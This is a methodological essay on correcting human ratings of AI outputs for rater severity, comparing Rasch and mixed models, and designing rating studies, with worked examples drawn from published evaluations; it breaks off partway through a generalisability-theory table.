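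Separate fits therefore share a zero point only if the groups of raters are equally severe on average. They may not be, because the 15 raters scored different numbers of systems, and the same rater's estimated severity varied noticeably from one system to another.

Separate panels of raters may also differ in strictness. In *Language-dependent variation in observed mechanistic performance of web-enabled large language models*, 20 experts, grouped into panels by language, gave 960 ratings to 480 answers about immunology. The two raters of each answer agreed well overall (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.709). But this doesn't establish that the panels were equally strict, because two members of a strict panel can agree perfectly.

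Fitting each system separately also discards links between raters. If two raters score different systems' summaries of the same article, their scores go into different fits. Within a fit, only summaries scored by two or more raters link the raters directly. There are 371 of these, about 20 per system, and connecting 15 raters takes at least 14, each joining raters not already linked. Where a link is missing, comparing the raters requires an assumption, such as that they received equally good summaries.

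The thresholds are also uncertain. Each rater gave about 22 ratings per system on average, or 88 scores across the four dimensions. That is slightly more than Linacre's minimum of 70 for a 7-point scale, but most raters rarely used the low categories.

Even the size of a logit can vary between fits. *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria* compares answers to 26 questions about hip replacement. GPT-4o's advantage in accuracy over a system called Consensus Premium was 3.06 logits in an ordinal model without a term for the question, and 3.95 logits when that term was added. Logits measure differences relative to the variation that a model leaves unexplained. Adding the term reduced that variation, so the larger figure doesn't mean that GPT-4o's advantage was greater than first estimated. If ratings of one system are noisier than ratings of another,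 separate fits can put the two on scales with different units.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a joint model with the system as an extra facet, but couldn't estimate it. This is probably because each summary belongs to only one system, so adding 1 to a system's value and subtracting 1 from the quality of all its summaries would leave every prediction unchanged. They could still do a joint analysis by fitting all the summaries and raters together without a term for the system, then averaging the summaries' estimated quality for each system.

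### Other ratings of AI output

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted a joint model of this kind to SummEval, a public set of human ratings of 1,600 news summaries from 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored the summaries on four dimensions. The quality estimates had a separation reliability of 0.86, so the ratings distinguished the summaries fairly well.

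In this study of AI judges, the choice of human raters made a good deal of difference to how well the human and AI estimates agreed, even after the model had corrected the human estimates for severity. Seven AI judges' estimates of the quality of 16 systems had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the corrected estimates from all eight human raters, and 0.69 with those from the experts alone. Crowdworkers must therefore have differed from experts in some way other than severity, perhaps by being less consistent or by having a different idea of quality.

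Rater severity made almost no difference in Shin, Li and colleagues (2026), *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*. Two experts judged whether 249 replies by CodeHelp, an AI tutor, to students on a C++ course met each of five requirements. Both had trained on the same examples and discussed 20 replies they had scored independently. Their severities were −0.036 and 0.036 logits, a difference of less than two percentage points for a requirement that half the replies meet. By comparison, the harshest examining board in *Consistency Analysis of Assessment Boards in University Entrance Examinations in Spain* had a severity of 0.725 logits.

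A single severity for each rater can still hide disagreements on specific questions. The first expert judged that the tutor had located the mistake in 54.2% of replies, compared with 48.2% for the second, but the second expert judged the suggested next steps correct more often (86.7% against 82.7%). These differences partly cancel out in the overall severities.

The study had only one tutor, so there was no ranking of systems to change. It did rank the five requirements by difficulty, and here the model's results conflict with the ratings:

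| Requirement | Replies that met it, average of the two experts | Model's probability for an average reply |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | 52% | 23% |
| Locates the mistake | 51% | 22% |
| Provides guidance | 40% | 54% |
| Gives accurate guidance | 89% | 89% |
| Suggests correct next steps | 85% | 89% |

The probabilities are for a student who gave the tutor enough information, as about 95% did. Shin and colleagues conclude that diagnosing mistakes was the hardest requirement, but according to the experts, the tutor's most common failure was not providing guidance. Both experts judged every reply on every requirement, and with complete data a Rasch model should rank the requirements in the same order as their totals. Averaging over better and worse replies would move the model's figures towards 50%, but far too little to close the gap. One of the two sets of figures must contain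 an error.

In *Modeling Rater Judgments on AI-Aided Rubrics*, ten experts rated 60 scoring rubrics, half of them written with AI assistance. Under the many-facet model, both the quality of the rubrics and the raters' behaviour differed substantially between the two halves. If raters treat the two kinds of rubric differently, a single severity estimate per rater can't fully correct the comparison. *Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) applied the model to 36,400 safety ratings of AI conversations, mainly to compare groups of raters.

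### When raters disagree about the systems

Large differences in severity need not affect a ranking, and a ranking can be unreliable even after a perfect correction for severity. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, had eight language models summarise the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis. Three Bangla speakers rated every summary from 1 to 5, and their mean ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Because all three rated everything, subtracting these means changes no system's position. Leaving out a rater does:

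| Raters | Top system | Rank of Claude 3 Haiku among eight |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Gemma 3 27B | 3 |
| Without the first | Claude 3 Haiku | 1 |
| Without the second | Gemma 3 27B | 4 |
| Without the third | Mistral Large | 8 |

A conventional analysis of variance, which compares the differences between systems with the random variation in individual ratings, found those differences highly significant (F = 18.62). Sadab and Sakhawat also compared the differences with how much the raters disagreed about the systems, which is the appropriate test if the conclusion should apply to other raters too. In this test, the differences were no larger than chance would produce (F = 0.59, p = 0.76).

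Much of the disagreement seems to be about length. Each additional emoji raised the third rater's score by 0.33 points and the first rater's by 0.09, but had no clear effect on the second's. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only summaries of the same sentence with the same number of emojis, Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from sixth place to first. A severity correction can't remove the effect of a preference for length, because that effect differs between systems.

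Two medical comparisons of chatbots hint at the same problem. In *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT and gemini responses to patient-oriented questions*, a study of questions about breast cancer, two raters scored ChatGPT significantly higher than Gemini for scientific accuracy, but the third found no significant difference (p = 0.519). In *The Quality of AI-Generated CABG Counseling*, a study of questions about heart surgery, DeepSeek's answers were rated significantly more accurate than ChatGPT's when the reviewers' scores were combined, but only one reviewer's scores showed this difference on their own. Each rater scored both chatbots, so a constant difference in severity can't explain these results. Chance might, since a similar difference can be significant in one rater's scores but not in another's.

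### An ordinal mixed model for the same data

An ordinal mixed model with rater effects could also correct OpenAI's ratings for severity. For one dimension, it could take the form

logit P(rating ≥ k) = βₛ + uₙ − ρⱼ − bₖ

where βₛ is the average quality of system s, uₙ is how much summary n differs from that average, ρⱼ is the rater's severity and bₖ is the cut point for category k. "Mixed" means that the model estimates some effects freely, here the systems' averages, and treats others as draws from a normal distribution, here the summaries and raters. Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022), in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, recommend such models for deriving scores for words or pictures from people's ratings. *CzeLex* uses them to score 9,601 Czech words.

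This model avoids the identification problem with the extra facet. The summaries' deviations have a mean of zero within each system, so a shift in all of them is no longer interchangeable with a shift in the system's average. The model also estimates all systems on one scale, and its standard errors for the systems account for how many summaries each system wrote.

Raters with few ratings affect the results less. If severities have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, and a rater's own data suggest a severity of 1 with a standard error of 0.5, the model shrinks the estimate to about

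1 × 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5

With a standard error of 0.1, the estimate would be 0.96. This is useful for OpenAI's data, where some raters scored few summaries, but the model assumes that the quality of the summaries a rater receives is unrelated to the rater's severity. If a team gave its strictest raters the worst summaries, the model would attribute some of the low scores to the wrong cause.

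Severity means much the same in both kinds of model, although its sign can differ. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) uses a mixed model in which a higher "severity" means a more lenient rater. The two approaches should usually give similar rankings if all of OpenAI's data are fitted jointly. T5's lead is large enough that it would probably stay ahead of the human-feedback models, but confirming this would require fitting the model.

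The basic mixed model moves all of a rater's cut points by the same amount, so it doesn't correct for centrality (overuse of the middle of the scale) or for strictness at only one point on the scale. According to *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, differences between raters in strictness at one point can change who passes an examination. OpenAI's raters might have differed in this way over the cap on accuracy scores. Separate thresholds for each rater can allow for both effects.

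Adding a rater effect can also leave an estimate nearly unchanged while making it much less certain. *Who and What?* (2026) reanalysed ratings from the POPQUORN dataset to see how they varied with the raters' backgrounds. One difference between groups of raters was 0.183 without individual rater effects and 0.187 with them, but its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160, and it was no longer significant. The model without those effects had treated many ratings from one person as if they came from many people. Analysts comparing systems can guard against the same mistake by adding a term for each combination of rater and system. Sadab and Sakhawat found the most important disagreement in these combinations. The choice between an ordinal and a linear model mattered less in POPQUORN, where the estimates from all versions correlated above 0.91.

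### How to tell whether corrected scores are better

Correcting ratings can change the ranking of outputs without improving it. One way to test a correction is to hide all of one rater's scores, correct the others', and see whether the corrected scores predict the hidden rater's order of the outputs better than raw means do. The hidden rater's severity doesn't matter because the test uses only the order. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could have run this test on the summaries that had several raters, but they don't report doing so. In the emoji study, the test would fail for any correction that only shifts each rater's scores. The three raters' average scores for the eight systems had pairwise rank correlations of −0.36, 0.07 and 0.00, so two raters' scores are almost no help in predicting the third's ranking.

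Shin and colleagues tested how well their model predicted ratings that they had left out. They added up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual ratings, so a score closer to zero is better. The model scored −1,419.0 with a term for whether the student had supplied enough information, and −1,421.5 without it. Every version they compared included rater severity, so the test can't show whether correcting for it helped. Predicting each rating only from the raw share of replies that met the requirement would score about −1,420, so the model's estimates of each reply's quality and each rater's severity didn't visibly improve its predictions.

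A correction can also be tested against known quality. In simulations, researchers choose the true values, generate ratings and check whether the model recovers them, as Uto and Ueno did for their generalised model. This shows that a method works if raters behave as the model assumes, but real raters may not. A more realistic test is to have real raters score outputs with planted errors. For example, a team could add a false sentence to copies of 50 good summaries, then give most of the originals to its severe raters and most of the altered copies to its lenient ones. The altered copies might then get higher raw mean ratings for accuracy, but a successful correction would put the originals ahead. None of the analyses of OpenAI's summaries, SummEval or CodeHelp included such a test.

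The remaining option is to compare the scores with something other than ratings. Shin and colleagues correlated their estimates of quality with automatic measures of the replies. Replies with higher estimates tended to be closer in meaning to the student's question (correlation 0.23) and shorter (about −0.2). These weak relationships are plausible, but the paper doesn't report the same correlations for raw totals, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the correction.

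Sadab and Sakhawat used a stronger criterion. They trained a classifier to guess a sentence's emotion from a system's emojis, reasoning that good emojis should preserve this information. The systems' mean ratings correlated at −0.19 with the classifier's success, and the individual raters' correlations were 0.07, 0.76 and −0.40. Sadab and Sakhawat don't treat this as evidence against either measure, since the ratings had not ranked the systems reliably.

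A team might instead check whether corrected rankings replicate more easily, as Riley and colleagues did for normalised scores in machine translation. Better replication would not show that the correction had removed bias, because a bias that recurs in every study would also make rankings more stable. When raters judge a summary's accuracy, the best criterion is a careful count of its unsupported statements. If corrected scores track that count more closely than raw scores do, the correction has brought the ratings closer to what they were meant to measure.

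## Is a severe rater mistaken?

Correcting ratings for severity assumes that severe and lenient raters judge the same property by the same standard, so that the difference between them is error. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the aim as separating the true quality of an output from the rater's behaviour. *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, by Niu, Bradley and colleagues, gives severity as an example of construct-irrelevant variance, meaning variation in scores that is unrelated to what the scores should measure.

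Treating a severe rater as mistaken is reasonable when the rating is for the accuracy of a summary. OpenAI's rubric sets the standard, and anyone can check a summary against its source. If a rater gives a 3 to a summary with one trivial slip, the researchers can point to the rule that the rater broke.

The view that a severe rater is mistaken is harder to defend for ratings of harm, because there is no source text to check them against. Someone who has often been the target of a slur may see a threat where another reader sees a bad joke. Helpfulness raises the same difficulty, because an explanation that helps a beginner may waste an expert's time.

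The question may also leave open whose harm counts. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), people rated AI-generated images separately for harm to themselves and harm to others. Latinx raters' average scores were 0.81 for harm to themselves and 1.20 for harm to others. Women gave higher scores than men on both questions, and the gap between the two questions was larger for White raters than for other raters. If there were only one question about harm, a rater who answered for themselves could look more lenient than one who answered for other people, even if they agreed about both kinds of harm.

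### Different standards or careless ratings

Suppose a rater scores every output half a logit lower than the others do. The rater may have a stricter standard, or may share the others' standard but apply it more harshly. The many-facet model estimates a severity of 0.5 logits in both cases, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not distinguish them.

Asking raters to review their own work can help show whether their unusual ratings are mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another in each of 500 pairs, and explained each answer. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed all the answers and explanations without knowing whose they were. In the paper's models, a typical annotator disagreed with the consensus about 18% of the time but later rejected only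 about 7% of their own answers. Many of the disagreements were therefore probably considered judgements. But the dataset had only four annotators, and people can stand by a mistake.

Chew and colleagues also propose checking who accepts whose answers. If some pairs of annotators regularly accept each other's reasoning and reject other people's, the group probably contains several standards. If everyone struggles with the same items, it is more likely that the group shares one standard and those items are hard.

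Other unusual raters may barely be applying a standard. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator who named a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. The annotator may have had a strict idea of what counts as emotion, participated little, or seen an unusual selection of items. The paper recommends recording "no emotion", "unclear" and missing answers separately, so that analysts don't mistake a missing answer for a judgement.

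### Who calls a conversation unsafe?

Niu and colleagues (2025) studied safety ratings from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). The dataset includes 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a Google chatbot into unsafe replies. Each of 104 raters in the United States judged all 350, giving 36,400 overall verdicts. The raters answered detailed questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of policy, and a single "yes" to any of them made the rater's verdict on the conversation "unsafe".

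Niu and colleagues call the share of "unsafe" verdicts the detection rate:

| Raters | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 21 | 39.1% |
| Black, Latino and multiracial | 58 | 33.9% |
| White | 25 | 28.7% |

Because everyone rated every conversation, the gap can't come from raters seeing different conversations. Niu and colleagues fitted a mixed logistic model with effects for each rater and conversation, and for race, gender and topic. White raters' log-odds of an "unsafe" verdict were 1.05 lower than Asian raters', with a standard error of 0.47, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2 logits.

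That estimate also applies only to conversations about gender and sex, the model's reference topic. For health, the estimated gap shrinks to 0.37, although this reduction was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.076).

The paper describes these differences as racial bias, and the word "detection" implies that there was something to detect. Both terms need a standard to judge the ratings against. The verdicts of Google's safety experts, which are included in the dataset, could serve as one. In 30% of the conversations, the experts said unsafe and most of the crowd said safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. By that standard the crowd was too lenient, and the Asian raters might have been the most accurate group, or they might have flagged the wrong conversations. Comparing each group's verdicts with the experts' on each conversation would help to decide, but Niu and colleagues don't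 report this comparison.

If the experts' policy isn't the right standard either, the gap shows only that the groups differed. For this reason, Aroyo and colleagues avoid describing such differences as bias. They also acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design.

Niu and colleagues also simulated teams of raters who decide by majority vote. They report a reliability of over 70% for diverse teams of 8 to 10 people, compared with 62% for smaller, homogeneous teams. Much of this difference is associated with team size. Average reliability was 62.2% for teams of three, 69.0% for teams of eight and 70.3% for teams of ten. The best mix of eight people reached 70.1%, only about one percentage point above the average for that size. Reliability here measures consistency between raters, so the simulation can't show that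 diverse teams are right more often.

Race alone predicted little in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), where 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The statistical procedure did not select race as a trait on its own, but race did change how strongly harm to children affected the ratings. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. Together, the selected traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits.

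*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), which analysed the DICES ratings, also found that the effects of race, gender and age depend on one another and on the conversation. A single severity for each racial group would therefore describe many individuals badly. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), which looks for differences in the safety rules that groups apply, warns against using them to predict what any individual will decide.

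### The case for keeping disagreement

Valerio Basile and colleagues argue for data perspectivism, the view that disagreement between raters is informative and that datasets should keep every rater's answers. Barbara Plank uses the term "human label variation" for a similar idea, that several labels for the same text can be defensible. If the same people are usually in the minority, a majority vote systematically discards their view.

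Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rating task. A prescriptive task asks all raters to apply one set of rules, so disagreement is a sign of error or unclear rules. A descriptive task asks raters for their own views, so disagreement is part of the result. On this account, a severe rater can be mistaken in a prescriptive task, but in a descriptive task only by misreporting their own view. A team that asks raters for their personal judgement of harm and then corrects the strict ones has switched from a descriptive task to a prescriptive one.

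Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, think that a Rasch model can correct for annotators' severity without erasing their disagreement. They applied the many-facet model to ratings of social media comments, and they interpret each annotator's severity as that person's perspective. Keeping this severity in the data lets developers train a classifier that predicts how a more or less tolerant reader would rate a comment.

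Quality checks still removed some perspectives, reducing the number of annotators from 11,143 to 8,472. The researchers excluded people who answered erratically, worked too fast or missed obvious targets of hate. They also excluded people with extreme severity estimates, which is hard to reconcile with treating severity as perspective unless there is other evidence that those people weren't paying attention.

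The scale's zero point also depends on who took part. More than 80% of the annotators identified as White, so if average severity defines zero, raters are "strict" or "tolerant" relative to a mostly White group. Sachdeva and Boudol ask who sets the scale when people and language models rate together, and the same question arises when all the raters are people.

A single severity per rater also can't describe someone whose severity depends on which group a comment is about. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, therefore tested for differential rater functioning by estimating each annotator's severity separately for comments about Black people and comments about white people. The median difference between the two was 0.35 logits for Black annotators and −0.03 for white annotators, with positive values meaning greater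 sensitivity to comments about Black people. The 0.38-logit gap between these medians corresponds to a factor of about 1.46 in the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers. Individuals within each group varied widely.

The paper calls this sensitivity, because "bias" would suggest a correct rating that doesn't exist. It still treats some sensitivities as better than others. It rejects any that reinforce white supremacy, and proposes training majority-group annotators towards the sensitivities of minority groups. These are ethical judgements about which standard to adopt, and they can't be derived from the model.

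### Can two people's ratings be added?

A team that keeps every rating may still want to combine them into one score. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that giving everyone the same scale isn't enough for this. They draw on the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, who studied how to choose for people when their utilities are uncertain, by averaging over the utility functions they might have. But stretching or shifting a person's utilities can change the average, even though it leaves that person's choices unchanged.

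Suppose P and Q rate the safety of two systems from 0 to 100. Q's ratings could take either of two forms, where each rating in the second form is three times the corresponding rating in the first, minus 100.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 80 |
| Q, narrow range | 60 | 40 |
| Q, wide range | 80 | 20 |
| Mean of P and narrow Q | 50 | 60 |
| Mean of P and wide Q | 60 | 50 |

Q prefers X in both cases and would make the same choices between gambles on the two systems. But Y wins with the narrow range, and X wins with the wide one.

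Boutilier's condition, that people agree on the best and worst outcomes and score them alike, removes this freedom. A single shared reference output would not, because each person could still stretch the scale around it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky present the condition as a requirement for averaging, but in the formal result they cite, it is sufficient when combined with a further axiom, not necessary.

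Correcting for severity doesn't solve the problem with P and Q. Subtracting each rater's mean doesn't change the spread of their ratings, so the winner still depends on Q's range. If we used z-scores, we would get a tie, but only by assuming that P and Q care equally about the difference. Mononen describes the same problem in economics in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. If a policymaker adds up people's expected utilities with a weight for each person, doubling someone's weight has the same effect as doubling their utilities, so we can't infer the two separately from choices.

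The many-facet Rasch model assumes a common scale, giving each output one latent quality and all raters the same unit. P and Q can therefore differ in severity but not in which system is safer. If they disagree about which is safer, the model treats the conflict as noise or misfit. That is appropriate when both are estimating a fact, such as how many statements in a summary are false, but not when each reports how harmful a reply is to someone like them. A careful analyst could discover from the poor fit that the raters have no common scale, but estimating their severities wouldn't give them one.

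Li and colleagues came closer to meeting Boutilier's condition. They used a question about the weather in Seattle as the example of 0 on their scale and a request for help with trafficking children as the example of 100. Most people would accept both, since a completely harmless request is easier to agree on than a perfect story. Even so, treating the worst case as equally bad for everyone is a rule of fairness, like one person, one vote, rather than something the ratings establish.

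### One corrected score, group scores or both

Whether anyone notices a problem can depend on what a study reports. Suppose 100 people each rate two chatbots for safety, where 5 is completely safe and 2 is harmful, and raters within a group agree. Each corrected score is the original rating minus that rater's deviation from the overall mean of 3.95.

| | Group 1 (80 raters) | Group 2 (20 raters) | All raters |
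|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A, raw | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Chatbot B, raw | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Chatbot A, corrected | 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Chatbot B, corrected | 3.7 | 4.7 | 3.9 |

Chatbot A has a slightly higher corrected mean, although a fifth of the raters find it harmful. The corrected scores for each group show this disagreement but understate it, because the correction treats Group 2 as 1.2 points too severe and raises its score from 2.0 to 3.2. If an analyst also removed the interaction between group and chatbot as bias, both groups would have the same scores, 4.0 and 3.9, which would no longer show that some raters find A harmful.

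The overall ranking also depends on how many raters come from each group. If the two groups counted equally, the means would be 3.25 for A and 3.75 for B, and B would rank first. Correcting for severity can't determine which weighting to use. A company might weight groups by their share of its users, or refuse to release a chatbot that any sizeable group finds harmful. It should make that choice before seeing the results and report it with the score.

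For dimensions with an enforceable standard, such as accuracy, one corrected score is usually enough. For harm, offence and helpfulness to different users, evaluators should report an overall score and an uncorrected score for each group of raters, each with its uncertainty and number of raters. They can correct for individual severity within a group if they have reason to think its members share a standard. Because groups explain only part of the disagreement, evaluators should also report how many raters found each system harmful. In the example, 20 out of 100 raters found A harmful and none found B harmful.

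## How should a rating study be designed?

Suppose a team wants to know which of two AI assistants, A or B, gives more harmful replies. Analysis can't fix every design mistake, so before collecting ratings the team should decide what counts as harm, what to ask raters, which answers they can choose from, who rates which replies and how many raters to hire.

### From a construct to questions

The Measuring Hate Speech project offers a method to copy, because its researchers defined a scale before they wrote any questions. *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) describes a continuum with eight levels. It runs from comments that defend or support a group of people, such as Muslims or women, through neutral comments, bias, hostility, dehumanisation and violence, to calls for genocide. The researchers collected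 example comments for the levels and wrote ten questions about different parts of the continuum. 11,143 annotators then rated 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit.

Nine of the questions had five answer options, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the overall question about hate speech had three. The researchers later merged options that annotators had not used as ordered steps.

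| Subject of the question | Difficulty in logits | Categories after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Negative or positive sentiment | −2.62 | 5 |
| Respect | −2.26 | 5 |
| Attacking or defending the group | −1.10 | 4 |
| Insult | −0.94 | 4 |
| Presenting the group as inferior or superior | −0.51 | 2 |
| Dehumanisation | 0.61 | 2 |
| Humiliation | 0.63 | 3 |
| Hate speech overall | 0.86 | 2 |
| Call for violence | 2.22 | 2 |
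| Call for genocide | 3.11 | 2 |

The difficulties come from Kennedy and colleagues, and the numbers of categories come from Sachdeva and Boudol. The 2020 calibration must have merged fewer categories, because its highest possible total was 32 steps rather than 21.

The questions' order of difficulty matched the researchers' expectations, which supports their construct. The spread of difficulty is useful because a question distinguishes best between comments near its own difficulty. Almost nobody thinks a mildly rude comment calls for genocide, so the genocide question can't separate two such comments, but the question about respect can.

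The eight levels were less well supported. Average scores rose from level to level, but scores for hostility and dehumanisation barely differed, nor did those for violence and genocide, and Kennedy and colleagues consider merging each pair. Some questions also overlapped. Answers about violence and genocide correlated at 0.93, perhaps partly because of a halo effect, since the same person answered every question about a comment. Ten answers from one annotator therefore contain less information than ten independent judgements, but more than a single answer. How strongly annotators agreed that a comment was hate speech explained only 36% of the variation in its final score.

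To copy this method, the team first has to narrow its construct. Insults, bad medical advice and instructions for making weapons are all harmful, but a reply can contain one without the others, so they don't form a single continuum. Suppose the team decides to measure how far a reply would help someone who wants to injure other people. It could describe levels from a reply that tries to dissuade the user to one that supplies a complete plan, find several examples of each, and ask questions of increasing difficulty:

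- Does the reply go along with the request?
- Does it contain information that is relevant to the harmful aim?
- Is the information specific enough to act on?
- Could someone without training carry out the plan using only this reply?

A question about encouragement would not belong on this scale, because a reply can encourage the user without giving any useful information. The team can ask it but should report the answers separately. If pilot raters say yes to the fourth question more often than to the third, they probably understood at least one of the two questions differently from the team.

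The hate speech instrument has a skip rule that is risky to copy. Annotators first marked which groups a comment was about, and if they marked none, they skipped most of the remaining questions. This gave careless workers a quick way to finish. The number of comments in which an annotator marked a group peaked at about 19 of 26, with a second peak at one. Each batch included six example comments that did concern a group, so the researchers could exclude annotators who marked groups in fewer than 20% of comments. This check and one on how well annotators' answers fitted the model left 8,472 people, and further checks left 7,619.

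The team also has to choose prompts. Hate speech makes up less than 1% of online comments, so Kennedy and colleagues used a preliminary model to find and oversample comments that were likely to be hateful. They gave every comment some chance of selection, which lets analysts weight the results back to normal proportions. A harmfulness study could also oversample provocative prompts. Such prompts might make up half of the study but only 1% of real use. If assistant A gives harmful replies to 10% of them and to 0.1% of ordinary prompts, about 5% of its replies are harmful in the study, but only 0.2% in real use.

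### Choosing and testing the categories

More categories allow finer distinctions only if raters use them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales, which avoid rounding. But some of the translation raters described earlier used only a few points on a slider from 0 to 100, and half of the hate speech questions ended up with two categories. Extra categories also require more data. By Linacre's minimum, estimating each rater's thresholds takes 50 ratings per rater even for a 5-point scale. Four or five categories are a reasonable starting point if the team can describe each one.

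Kennedy and colleagues suspect that vague answers contributed to their problems, since people can disagree about where "agree" ends and "strongly agree" begins. They expect clearer answers to reduce differences in severity. For the question about specific information, the team could offer these:

1. The reply contains nothing relevant.
2. It names a general approach.
3. It gives some steps but leaves out something essential.
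4. It gives every step.

A pilot can show whether raters use the categories as intended. Suppose the pilot replies are all about as harmful as the question is difficult, and the raters have average severity, so that θ − δ − ρ = 0. Under the Rasch model, the threshold between two neighbouring categories is then the logarithm of the ratio of ratings in the lower category to ratings in the higher one.

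| Categories | Number of ratings in each | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 60, 12, 48, 30 | 1.61, −1.39, 0.47 |
| 1 and 2 merged | 72, 48, 30 | 0.41, 0.47 |
| 2 and 3 merged | 60, 60, 30 | 0.00, 0.69 |

With all four categories, the first threshold is higher than the second because raters seldom chose category 2. In a real pilot, the replies would differ in harmfulness, and software would estimate each reply's harmfulness and the thresholds together.

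Both mergers put the thresholds in order, so the team has to choose between them by what the categories mean. Rewording category 2 and running another pilot may be better. Kennedy and colleagues also checked whether comments with more hateful answers had higher average scores on the whole scale. If replies rated 2 are no more harmful on average than replies rated 1, raters are not treating the two categories as ordered.

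The team should finish merging rating categories before the main study. Kennedy and colleagues merged categories and removed poorly fitting annotators over four rounds of analysis, all using the same ratings. The good fit they report is therefore weaker evidence than the same fit in new ratings would be.

### Who rates which replies

Suppose the team has 20 raters and 405 prompts, which produce 810 replies. The table compares three plans.

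| Plan | Who rates what | Total ratings | What the team can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full crossing | Every rater scores all 810 replies | 16,200 | Assistants, replies and raters |
| Linked incomplete plan | Every rater scores both replies to 5 shared prompts and to 20 prompts of their own | 1,000 | Assistants, replies and raters, but less precisely |
| Disjoint groups | Ten raters score only A and ten score only B, with one rating per reply | 810 | Assistants, only by assuming that the two groups are equally severe |

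Randomly assigning raters to disjoint groups makes it more plausible that the groups are equally severe on average, but they can still differ by chance. If raters' severities have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between the average severities of two groups of ten has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/10) = 0.22 points. Having the same people rate more replies doesn't reduce this error.

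In the linked plan, the shared prompts put all the raters on one scale. Without them, the team could still compare the two assistants, because every rater scores both, but it could not compare individual replies scored by different raters.

A linked plan can use far fewer ratings than a full one. Linacre (1997), in *Judging Plans and Facets*, starts from a full plan in which 12 judges rate three essays by each of 32 students, giving 1,152 ratings. He then shows linked plans with 180 and 96 ratings that still place everyone on one scale, though less precisely. In the smallest plan, only one judge reads each essay, but three different judges read each student's work. Judges can therefore be compared through the students they share, assuming that a student's three essays reflect the same ability. Linacre also advises checking the links while rating is under way, so that a few extra assignments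 can connect any isolated group.

Researchers disagree about how much overlap is enough. *Judging Plans and Facets* requires only that everything be connected. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, a study of examiners, cites guidance that 7% of the data is enough but found very little evidence for that figure. It describes one simulation in which 3, 6 or 8 shared performances per examiner gave almost identical estimates, and another study in which estimates became steadily less consistent as examiners shared fewer performances. In the linked plan above, 10 of each rater's 50 replies (20%) are shared. Kennedy and colleagues included six example comments in each annotator's batch of 26 (23%), and also had four people rate each of the remaining comments.

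The arrangement of the overlap also matters. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, 99 raters each scored four pieces of music, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next, forming a ring. All the raters are connected, but many only through long chains of other raters. If the estimated difference in severity between neighbours has a standard error of 0.5 logits, the standard error for raters on opposite sides of the ring is about 2.5. If everyone had scored the same two pieces, it would have been about 0.5 for any two raters.

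In *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023) found that a common set was the best choice when most people's work gets only one rating. Errors were smaller when two raters scored everyone, and it then made little difference whether a rater shared many people with two colleagues or one person with each of many colleagues.

A common set should cover the whole scale. Casabianca, Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation*, recommend a large set with responses at every score level. They also found that scores from automated scoring software did not connect human raters adequately. Myford (2000), in *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, had all raters of an English speaking test score six benchmark recordings. Even fewer than six were enough to put all the raters on one scale, but recordings of strong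 speakers gave the most stable links and those of weak speakers the least stable. This doesn't establish which end of a harmfulness scale would work best. But a shared reply that every rater gives the lowest rating doesn't show who is harsher, so the team should include replies that divide opinion.

### How many raters and how many prompts

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give three to five raters per output as an example of enough repetition to separate quality from rater error. The number the team needs depends on what it wants to compare, and the team can calculate it using generalisability theory. This method splits the variance of scores into parts due to the things being compared, the raters, the tasks and their combinations, then predicts how reliable other designs would be.

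Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied it to a Chinese exam. Thirty students each wrote two stories and two emails, and two trained raters scored every text from 0 to 6. For the stories, the variance had these parts:

| Source of variance | Meaning | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Student (s) | Some students write better | 0.286 |
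| Task (t) | Some tasks are harder | 0.090 |
| Rater (r) | Some raters are harsher | 0.091 |
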